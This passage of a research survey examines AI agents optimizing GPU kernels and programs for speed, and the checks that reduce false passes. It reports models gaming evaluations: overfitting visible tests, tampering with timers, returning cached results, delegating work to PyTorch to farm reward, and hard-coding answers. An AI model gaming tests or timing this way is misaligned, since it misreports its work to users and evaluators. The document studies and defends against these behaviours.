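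Cui and colleagues name visible-test overfitting as one source of large speedups, but they don't count it separately. In their main example, the agent worked out how the benchmark used the program and rewrote the program to suit that pattern, without changing the test code. Their stricter instructions say, for example, that a dictionary lookup must return the stored value and may not calculate it from the key. A program that breaks this rule gives right answers only when the data follow the benchmark's pattern.

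In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) found a clearer set of false passes. One task required the program to find a match in an array. The agents could read the code that generated practice inputs, which always put the only match in one part of the array. Twelve final answers, seven by Qwen3.8-27B and five by Kimi-K2.7, searched that part first. They passed on every input from the practice generator but failed the final check, which put an earlier match elsewhere.

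The seven cases from Cui and colleagues are probably an undercount. The expert examined only suspicious results, so a shortcut with a believable fivefold speedup could easily have gone unnoticed. The paper also doesn't report how many of the seven failed the hidden correctness tests, so we can't calculate a false-pass rate.

### A fairer baseline and four sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues corrected two weaknesses in KernelBench, which compares a model's kernels with PyTorch. One was that the PyTorch baseline ran without TF32, a mode that speeds up work on ordinary 32-bit numbers by using Tensor Cores, the circuits for fast matrix multiplication in recent Nvidia processors. PyTorch leaves this mode off by default, and turning it on takes one line of code and slightly reduces precision. A kernel that uses TF32 can therefore look much faster than standard PyTorch without being better written.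 They turned the mode on for PyTorch too, which made the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

The other weakness was the narrow range of test inputs, which let through kernels like GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut. The hidden test runs each kernel on the original inputs and on three altered versions, with every number multiplied by 3, by 0.01 or by −1. A kernel must pass on all four to count as correct. Speed is still measured only on the original inputs, so the hidden test catches incorrect kernels that pass the original test but misses speedups that occur only on those inputs.

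The table shows how each correction changed GPT-5.5's average speedup, using the fastest correct kernel of the five it wrote for each problem. The averages are geometric means, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast average to 1.

| Problems | Original test | With one correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 |
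| Level 2, chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) | 0.85 |
| All levels | 1.43 | Not reported | 0.88 |

Most of the drop at level 2 came from correcting the baseline, because many of those problems include a matrix multiplication. Level 1 has more simple operations like ReLU, which are easier to skip, so the hidden inputs made a larger difference there. With both corrections, none of the seven models averaged a speedup above 1 at any level. A KernelBench result such as MaxCode's median speedup of 3.17 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

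The kernels were fast in some settings. When Zhang and colleagues switched to 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged a speedup of 1.63 at level 2. They saved time by combining several operations and avoiding memory reads and writes, which matters more when the multiplication itself takes less time.

On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the original inputs but failed on a hidden set. Of these 35 problems, 26 were at level 1. Because one such kernel from any model was enough to count a problem, 35 out of 250 is not a false-pass rate.

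Some of these kernels contained ordinary numerical errors. One, written by GPT-5.5, calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. This needs only one pass through the data, but it loses accuracy when the two quantities are large and nearly equal. The kernel was accurate on the original inputs but off by up to 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

### Four exploits among 453 fast kernels

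After both corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two models check each one's code for exploits. GPT-5.5 flagged 40 kernels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14, but they agreed on only six. Manual review cleared two of the six, which had fixed loop lengths to match the problem's dimensions, a standard practice in kernel programming. That left four confirmed exploits, or 0.9% of the 453 kernels.

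The fastest of the four, by Kimi K2.6, ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch but matched predictions with the wrong target values. The final output was an average over about a billion random numbers, so the mistake hardly changed it. A kernel by Gemini 3 Flash replaced a calculated scaling factor with a constant that is wrong if one of the groups in the data is empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a network from zeros instead of random values and gained about 2% in speed. The effect of the starting values had faded by the end of the 512-step input.

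The remaining kernel, by GPT-5.5, is a doubtful case. It multiplies a long row of numbers and stops as soon as the running product reaches exactly zero, which happens quickly with the test inputs. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the output is correct unless an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row. This looks more like a narrow speedup, because the kernel would lose its advantage on rows whose product never reaches zero.

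The number of wrong kernels could also be higher than four. Only Claude flagged another eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose outputs stayed within the allowed error. Counting them would bring the total to 12, or 2.6% of the kernels.

### When the allowed error is larger than the answer

Kernels often add numbers in a different order from PyTorch, which changes the rounding, so a test has to allow small errors. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that KernelBench uses a fixed error limit, which is 0.01 for 16-bit numbers.

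This fails when the right answers are very small. Softmax, for example, turns a row of numbers into positive values that add up to 1. In KernelBench the row has 393,216 numbers, so the average value is about 0.0000025, and an all-zero output is well within the allowed error. Agarwal and colleagues found that all-zero outputs would pass on four of the first 60 problems with 16-bit numbers, and on two with 32-bit numbers.

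Two kernels in the researchers' own experiments passed because of this weakness, though neither is described as outputting all zeros. One split each softmax row into pieces of 1,024 numbers and treated each piece as a complete row. Its rows added up to 384 instead of 1, but it passed with a speedup of 1.74, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and recorded a speedup of 283. The researchers investigated it because that speed was physically impossible.

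Agarwal and colleagues note that both kernels came from random sampling "with no optimisation pressure", so kernels like these can appear without a loop. Selecting the fastest kernel made matters worse by putting a wrong one at the top of the results.

More test inputs, even hidden ones, would not help here if they allow the same error. The formula for the escape rate assumes that a test catches every wrong output, but here the output can be wrong on every input and still pass. By the same arithmetic, an all-zero softmax would apparently pass all four input sets used by Zhang and colleagues, who allow an error of 0.001. Returning zeros is sometimes correct, however. Zhang and colleagues removed three problems whose correct output was always zero, on which GPT-5.5 had recorded speedups of 34 to 235 times by returning zeros directly.

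A stricter limit on numerical error can raise the average speedup without making any kernel faster. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the allowed error from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of level 1 problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The stricter test mostly removed problems that involve adding up many numbers, where rounding differences are largest and the kernels tended to be slow, so the average rose.

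### Lower precision and false timings

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran optimization agents on 235 kernel problems taken from real AI models. Most problems came with about 16 sets of input sizes. In each round, several agents worked independently, and agents in the next round could build on all valid kernels from earlier rounds. Runtime checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions (14.5%).

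| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moved work to where the timer did not count it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned stored results during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Lower precision is the hardest of these to classify. A submission might calculate with 16-bit numbers, which is faster, and convert the result back to 32 bits. Lin and colleagues permit this if the input and output formats match and the result stays within a tight error limit. Zhang and colleagues go further and build a form of reduced precision into their baseline. Whether lower precision counts as an exploit therefore depends on how much accuracy the user needs. If larger inputs push the error past that limit, the kernel is a false pass.

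The next three rows are ways of tampering with the measurement, and together they account for 7.4% of submissions. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains why timing a kernel by itself is risky. A kernel can hide work from its own timer, but when it runs inside a complete AI system, either that work still takes time or the system uses results that aren't ready.

Budanaz and colleagues had to inspect far fewer answers, only 54 of 10,633. When the agents in their study asked for a score, they saw only the speedup, not the program's output, and every score used fresh inputs. One agent tried to use its program's running time to learn about the hidden inputs, but gained nothing because the final check used different ones. But the two rates can't be compared directly, because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions. The rejections in SOL-ExecBench also depended partly on a language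 model's judgment. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the two models flagged 48 kernels between them but agreed on only 6.

### Correct outputs without a new kernel

In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language for graphics processors, and found six exploits that don't fit any of these groups. The model sometimes called PyTorch's own operation instead of writing a kernel, or added a kernel that only copied its input or changed nothing. It also wrote kernels whose results the program ignored, put the new code in a branch that never ran, or defined a kernel and never used it.

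Such a program can be correct on every input and its timing can be accurate. It simply leaves the real work to PyTorch. The reward during training made this attractive. An incorrect kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned

R = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s))

where s is its speedup over PyTorch's compiler. A program that merely matches the compiler earns 0.55, and one that takes twice as long still earns 0.43. Without further checks, calling PyTorch's operation would be a safe way to earn about half the maximum reward. Tehrani and colleagues set the reward to 0 if the program never launched a kernel of its own, and had another model look for subtler cases. They don't report how often each exploit occurred.

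### Fast only on the measured inputs

Reusing the same inputs can also exaggerate the speed of a correct program. When Budanaz and colleagues timed one program by Qwen3.8-27B on fixed inputs, they measured a speedup of 5,309x because the program had stored an earlier result. On new inputs the speedup was 20x, which is still large.

The evidence for specialization to particular input sizes is more mixed. The kernels that Redko and colleagues requested for ten input sizes were correct about equally often at every size and mostly shared the same hardware settings. This is the opposite of overfitting, at least when the model gets a single attempt and no timings. A loop that shows timings encourages tuning for the measured sizes, and Gallego's agents did this by writing special code paths for them.

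Speed can also depend on the machine. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), one correct kernel's speedup differed by a factor of 21.4 between machines. Budanaz and colleagues found that 29% of the C programs used instructions specific to one type of processor. Of the rest, 99% still gave correct outputs on a second machine.

### Which cases would grow with more rounds

The table sorts the cases by outcome. The last column is a prediction based on how loops select programs, because none of these studies counted the outcomes round by round.

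| Outcome | Examples | Likely effect of more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on unseen inputs | The ReLU shortcut and the 12 programs that searched one part of the array first | Grows if skipping work makes wrong programs faster |
| Fast only on tested inputs | Special paths for measured sizes | Grows, because every round rewards speed on the same inputs |
| Looser precision | 16-bit arithmetic in a 32-bit problem | Grows at first, then levels off once the program uses the lowest precision that passes |
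| Interference with timing | Stored results and altered timers | Grows unless the loop detects and rejects it |

The error-tolerance problem would grow in the same way as other wrong outputs, but even hidden inputs might not reveal it. Rejecting exploits between rounds should slow the growth of all four. In SOL-ExecBench, for example, later agents could build only on kernels that had passed the checks, so an exploit could spread only if the checks missed it. Lin and colleagues don't report how many submissions they rejected in each round, so it is unclear whether agents found more exploits over time or learned to avoid them.

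Some kernel studies vary the number of rounds, but they report correctness on the usual tests. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B produced 10 correct kernels out of 56 with one round and 17 with three. Four independent attempts produced only 11. Each method produced three kernels that appeared faster than PyTorch. Tehrani and colleagues report that their trained model's correctness rose from 77.0% with one attempt to 83.7% with three. Neither study reports how many of the additional correct kernels would fail on unseen inputs.

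More rounds do not reliably make kernels faster. *KernelBenchX* found that refinement repaired many kernels but often failed to improve their speed, and sometimes reduced it. Error messages show the model what to fix, but a slow kernel may need a different overall plan. Average speed could also have fallen because the newly repaired kernels were slower than the ones that worked from the start. When Agarwal and colleagues asked a model to speed up 11 working kernels over two rounds, the overall speedup was 1.000, meaning no overall gain. If a loop stops finding real improvements, it may be able to raise the score only through exploits.

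Whole programs left more room for improvement. In a small experiment, Cui and colleagues let one agent finish, then had a new session continue from its code and a written summary. The second session improved the verified speedup in all eight trials, by a factor of 1.02 to 2.48. Budanaz and colleagues varied the amount of feedback. Agents that received no scores produced code with speedups about 12% lower, but allowing more than one final submission made no measurable difference. Neither group counted shortcuts by round in these experiments.

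The best evidence on longer searches comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose agents built 30 systems, such as databases and compilers, with no speed goal. The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests never disappeared. With two of the three search methods, the typical gap grew after longer searches. It changed less with the third method, which always kept the best program so far. The largest gaps often grew as the search continued.

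Part of that growth may be automatic, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero and the gap can become large only after the visible score has risen. Comparing programs with the same visible score at different steps would show whether longer searches produce less reliable code.

In one of their searches, selection replaced a better program with a worse one. An agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because its visible score was higher.

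## Checks that reduce false passes, and what they cost

A table of stored answers fails on almost any new input. A loop that optimizes an existing program can generate new inputs as often as needed, because the slow reference program supplies the right answers. AlphaCodium, a 2024 system that writes contest programs from problem statements, also adds its own tests, but its model has to predict the expected outputs, and a wrong prediction can lead the system to break a correct program.

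### Running both programs on the same inputs

In differential testing, a generator produces a valid input, the original program and the rewrite both run on it, and a checker compares their outputs. One genuine difference is enough to reject the rewrite.

How well this works depends on the generator. Suppose it tests the faulty binary search on lists of three different numbers in random order, with a target from the list. The search is wrong a third of the time, so ten inputs would expose it with 98% probability. If the generator instead draws the list and the target from numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, the target is almost never in the list, so both programs almost always return −1 and differ on only about one input in a million.

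The generator also has to stay within the limits on valid inputs. If every caller passes a sorted list, binary search is a good optimization, and a test with an unsorted list would wrongly reject it. Contest problems state these limits, but a function in a large project may depend on conditions that nobody wrote down.

Some faults appear only on large inputs, where the reference program is slowest. With signed 32-bit integers, the sum of the numbers from 1 to N fits as long as N is at most 65,535. But the formula N(N + 1)/2 multiplies before it divides, and the product overflows once N reaches 46,341. Tests with N between 1 and 1,000 will never expose this error, while each test with N drawn uniformly from 1 to 65,535 has a 29% chance of exposing it.

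Comparing the outputs can be difficult too. If the task allows any matching position, or the same items in any order, the checker must test whether an answer is acceptable instead of whether it is identical. For decimal numbers, a common rule accepts a new value y in place of the old value x if

|y − x| ≤ a + r|x|

where a is a fixed allowance and r is a share of the correct value. The all-zero softmax passed because a was 0.01 and the correct values averaged 0.0000025. With a = 0.00000001 and r = 1%, a zero in place of an average value would fail.

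Programs that use random numbers or several threads may give different outputs on the same input. Running the reference program twice will often reveal this. Giving both programs the same random seed helps only if they use the random numbers in the same order, which a new algorithm may not do. The remaining option is to compare averages over many runs, but averages can hide errors, as they did for the kernel that paired its predictions with the wrong targets.

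### What 299 passes support

If a program is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, the probability that it passes 299 random tests is at most

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%

It takes 299 passes without a failure to support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The number of tests needed is about three divided by the failure rate, so a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests and one in a million takes about three million. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes a way to avoid this linear growth. It combines random testing with partial evaluation, which simplifies a program in advance using what is already known about its input. The company reports that the computation then grows only with the logarithm of a bug's rarity.

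The 1% figure applies only to inputs from the same generator. After 299 passes on lists that almost never contain the target, the binary search could still fail on a third of the searches that users make.

The calculation also assumes that nobody used the 299 tests to choose the program. Suppose 50 candidates are each wrong on 1% of inputs, and their faults are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them passes all 299 tests is about 92%. Keeping that risk below 5% would take 685 tests, even if the model wrote all 50 programs before seeing any results. It takes less testing to let the loop pick a winner first and then draw 299 new inputs for that program alone.

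Most of the time goes to running the reference program. If it takes 2 seconds per input and the new program takes 0.1, the 299 comparisons require about ten minutes for the reference program and 30 seconds for the new one. Storing the reference outputs lets you test more candidates on the same inputs without rerunning the reference program, but every new input requires another slow run.

### Where each check has been tried

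Several of these checks come from work on correctness, and some have been tried only on finished programs. The table shows how the studies discussed so far used each check when optimizing for speed.

| Check | Use in optimizing for speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Differential testing on new inputs | Mostly for kernels | Runs of the slow reference program |
| Separate tests for feedback, selection and final judgement | Only in part, with separate workloads for feedback and scoring | More tests |
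| Fresh inputs for every score | Used by Budanaz and colleagues | New reference outputs each time |
| Tests written to separate candidates | Carried over from correctness tasks | Model calls and possible errors in the tests |
| Continued doubt after a visible pass | Carried over from correctness tasks | Model calls |
| Early stopping | Number of rounds varied, but false passes not counted | Lost speedups |
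| Repeated timing on several input sizes | Repetition is common, but the larger sizes often appear only in the final evaluation | More runs |
| Review by people or models | Used between rounds on kernels | Reviewers' time and false alarms |
| Proof of equivalence | A bounded check of ten finished programs | Specifications and computing time |

None of these speed studies compared the false-pass rate of the same loop with and without a check, so the benefits in the next few examples are either calculated or taken from results on other tasks.

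### Three sets of tests

A loop uses tests for three purposes, and each can have its own set. The model gets the results of the feedback tests while it revises the code. The software then runs the surviving candidates on the selection tests and picks the fastest one that passes. The final tests check that program, and neither the model nor the selection rule has used them before.

In the earlier worst case, 60% of candidates are correct, 6% are false passes, and every false pass is faster than every correct program. If separate selection tests catch 80% of the false passes, the chance of returning a wrong program falls from 39% to 9% with eight candidates, but only from 95% to 45% with 50. A long search therefore needs much stronger selection tests than a short one.

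If the winner fails the final tests, the user can keep the reference program. Trying the runner-up on the same tests would turn them into selection tests, so the runner-up needs a new final set. This is practical when a generator can supply inputs, but a fixed collection with only two or three visible tests per problem has too few to divide into selection and final sets.

Fresh inputs in every round give a wrong program more chances to fail. Suppose each round uses 20 inputs and the current best program is wrong on 1% of inputs. If the inputs stay the same, it has an 82% chance of passing all five rounds. If they change every round, the chance falls to 37%. This gain depends on retesting the current best program alongside its challenger each round, but many loops test only the challenger. Limiting what each result reveals, as the Ladder does, can also slow overfitting to a fixed set.

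New test inputs from a flawed generator can still miss the same fault, as the practice inputs did in Budanaz and colleagues' array-search task.

### Tests that tell candidates apart

A test that every candidate passes doesn't help choose between them. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore based new tests on how the candidate programs behaved. For each problem, eight open models each wrote eight programs. The system ran all 64 on the existing tests and recorded which tests each program passed.

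It then used two methods to write new tests. In the first, a model received the two programs with the highest pass rates, plus three others that differed most in which tests they passed, and looked for cases the tests had missed. In the second, a model received five programs with similar results and had to write tests that at least one passed and at least one failed. More of the second method's tests survived the later filtering.

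After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had risen from 10.76 to 35.04, and pass@1 had fallen from 43.80% to 31.22%. If the problems had stayed the same and all the tests were correct, this would mean that about 29% of the programs first counted as correct were wrong. But the set of problems grew, and faulty tests also lower pass@1. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the fall alone doesn't prove that the tests improved, and that their tests aren't guaranteed to be correct.

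Training results give some further evidence that stronger tests help. Qwen3-4B averaged 44.8 on a group of coding benchmarks before this training, 46.6 after training on the initial tests, and 49.0 after training on the third-round tests. The stronger tests therefore account for 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained, though the later data also had more problems.

In a speed loop, the reference program would remove one weakness of this method. Ruan and colleagues delete any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, because its expected output is probably wrong, but some of those tests may be valid and very hard. With a reference program, a model can look for an input on which two candidates disagree, and the reference output shows whether one or both are wrong.

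### Asking again after a pass

The Skeptical-Agent in *RefineRL* keeps revising a program even after the program passes the visible tests. After a failure, the model receives the failing test. After a pass, it receives a prompt to check whether the program is correct, whether it hard-codes the visible tests, and whether it uses as little time and memory as possible. The agent stops after eight passes in a row or 16 attempts in total. After four failures in a row, it starts again from the problem statement.

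The table shows the share of contest problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved on hidden tests. The researchers had trained the model for this kind of refinement. Every method except the first allowed up to 16 attempts.

| Method | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.40% | 61.57% | 59.81% |
| New attempts until one passes | 74.25% | 64.71% | 62.32% |
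| Revisions until one passes | 74.36% | 64.29% | 62.77% |
| Skeptical-Agent | 75.97% | 67.82% | 64.66% |

The agent beat both methods that stopped at the first visible pass by 1.6 to 3.5 points, or about three to seven problems per benchmark. Some of the gain could come from the restart rule, which may help the agent find more programs that pass the visible tests. However, when the researchers changed only the number of consecutive passes required before stopping, raising it from one (no re-checking) to eight improved the score substantially.

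Repeated checking did little damage on LiveCodeBench v6, where the trained model broke a correct program in 0.53% of rounds and over-refinement spoiled its answer on 2.29% of problems. In the study by Wang-Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke 29.3% of correct programs per round. Training probably explains part of the difference. On v6, the agent scored 62.07% with the untrained model, 63.79% after ordinary reinforcement learning on contest problems, and 67.82% after training that included examples of refinement.

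This takes a moderate amount of compute for a small model and could take a lot for a large one. The trained model averaged 8.66 rounds per problem at about 17,600 tokens per response, or roughly 150,000 tokens per problem. It was about four times as fast as writing 16 programs in parallel and choosing one that passed.

The Skeptical-Agent never measures speed, and it returns its last version instead of the fastest. In a speed loop, it would make sense to re-check only the fastest version and compare any revision with the reference program before accepting it. Otherwise, each round of re-checking would add another candidate to the search.

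### Stopping earlier and timing more carefully

Fewer rounds give the loop fewer chances to select a wrong program. In the worst case above, without separate selection tests, stopping at 8 candidates instead of 50 cuts the risk from 95% to 39%. A loop can stop when further rounds bring no improvement on the selection tests, which loses only the speedups that later rounds might have found. In the data-science study by Gong and colleagues, most accepted revisions came before the third round, so skipping that round would have lost little.

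Early stopping can't remove false passes that exist at the start, which included most of Claude's in the study of SWE-bench issues. Stopping at the first visible pass also prevents the re-checking that helped RefineRL's model. A loop with a strong check can safely run more rounds than one that relies on a few examples.

Timing needs its own checks, because a correct program can still be slower for the user. Suppose program A takes 1 millisecond on 1,000 items, and its time quadruples whenever the input doubles. Program B takes 3 milliseconds on the same input, but its time only doubles. At 2,000 items, A is faster, taking 4 milliseconds to B's 6. At 4,000, A is slower, taking 16 milliseconds to B's 12. Timing both programs at several sizes shows this change, and timing the faster program again on new inputs removes any advantage it got from a lucky measurement.

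Timing each candidate 25 times at each of three input sizes takes 75 runs, so it is faster to time most candidates briefly and run the full measurement only on the best few. In Deng and colleagues' loop, timing only the first run of each patch reduced tampering. Better timing does not directly catch wrong outputs, and can only give a warning when a program appears to finish faster than it could have read its data.

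### Review by people and models

A reviewer can notice a special case or a missing step that no test reaches. Cui and colleagues had an expert examine suspicious results, and Lin and colleagues used a language model and runtime checks to reject kernels between rounds. But reviewers can disagree. The two models in the audit by Zhang and colleagues disagreed on most of the kernels they flagged.

False passes are hard to find automatically because they usually don't crash. They are a kind of logic bug, meaning behavior that breaks the rules a program should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A loop that optimizes code for speed may therefore not need an elaborate review system, though the study was about security and did not examine code rewritten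 to run faster.

The reference program can also settle many disagreements between reviewers. If a reviewer suspects an error, they can propose an input that should expose it, and the loop can run both programs on that input. If the input is valid and the outputs differ, the error is confirmed, and the input can be added to the feedback tests. People then only need to judge cases where the outputs agree but the code still looks suspicious, or where it is unclear whether an input is valid.

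### Checking all inputs within limits

A bounded check tests every input up to a chosen size. For the two search programs, there are 3,906 lists of up to five items with five possible values, or 19,530 combinations of list and target. A computer can run both programs on all of them in moments. The binary search fails on a list as short as [2, 1] when the target is one of the two values.

A model checker can cover far more inputs because it represents them as logical conditions instead of running them one by one. If it finds no difference, that is stronger evidence than 299 random passes, which can miss a rare fault, but the result holds only within the checker's limits. For example, a checker that follows each loop for at most 100 steps will never reach the formula's error at N = 46,341.

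Anupam and colleagues examined ten programs that their search had already produced, so their experiment doesn't show how bounded checking would perform as an acceptance rule during the search. Used that way, it could reject wrong programs before the loop builds on them. But long loops, decimal arithmetic and complicated data structures can quickly make the check too slow.

### Proofs for every input

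A full proof covers inputs of any size. For the sum from 1 to N, it takes two steps. The formula is right for N = 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it is right for some N, adding the next number gives

N(N + 1)/2 + (N + 1) = (N + 1)(N + 2)/2

which is the formula for N + 1. It is therefore right for every positive N.

However, this proof assumes whole numbers of unlimited size, so it doesn't cover a program with 32-bit integers, where the multiplication can overflow. Proving that program correct would require limiting N to 46,340 or changing the order of the calculation. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a proof establishes only what its specification and its model of the program cover, and that choosing the right specification becomes the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

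Optimization has an advantage here too, because the reference program already defines the right outputs. A proof must show that the optimized program gives the same output as the reference on every valid input. Someone still has to define which inputs are valid, which outputs count as the same, and how the programming language or processor behaves.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a mistake by the model does no harm, because a small proof-checking program rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. The model can retry any number of times without the overfitting that weak tests allow, provided it can't change the statement it has to prove.

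### What the 2026 proofs suggest about cost

In the past, this kind of proof took too much expert work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names CompCert, an optimizing C compiler with a proof of correctness, as one of the first major successes of large-scale verification. CompCert's correctness proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The same proofs cover every program CompCert compiles, but a language model may propose a different algorithm each time, and each needs a new proof.

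Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a process that takes much less effort. Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 entry points from existing fuzz tests, which feed programs many automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude proved that, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed assertion.

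This guarantee is much weaker than equivalence. The faulty binary search never crashes, so it could meet the guarantee and still return the wrong position. The result shows that models can now write very long proofs about compiled code, the form in which a performance engineer's changes eventually run. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. They don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking or faulty hardware.

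*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. People don't have to read all of it, but the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules being right. That is 0.4% as much text, though still a lot to review for one faster function. When optimizing code over many rounds, it makes sense to run differential tests in every round and attempt a proof only for the version that wins.

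In one part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The project then ran both interpreters on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that they agreed on 99.95% of the programs and that the differences were known edge cases. The interpreters therefore disagreed on about 850 programs despite the proof, and a differential test with only 299 programs would have had an 86% chance of finding no disagreement.
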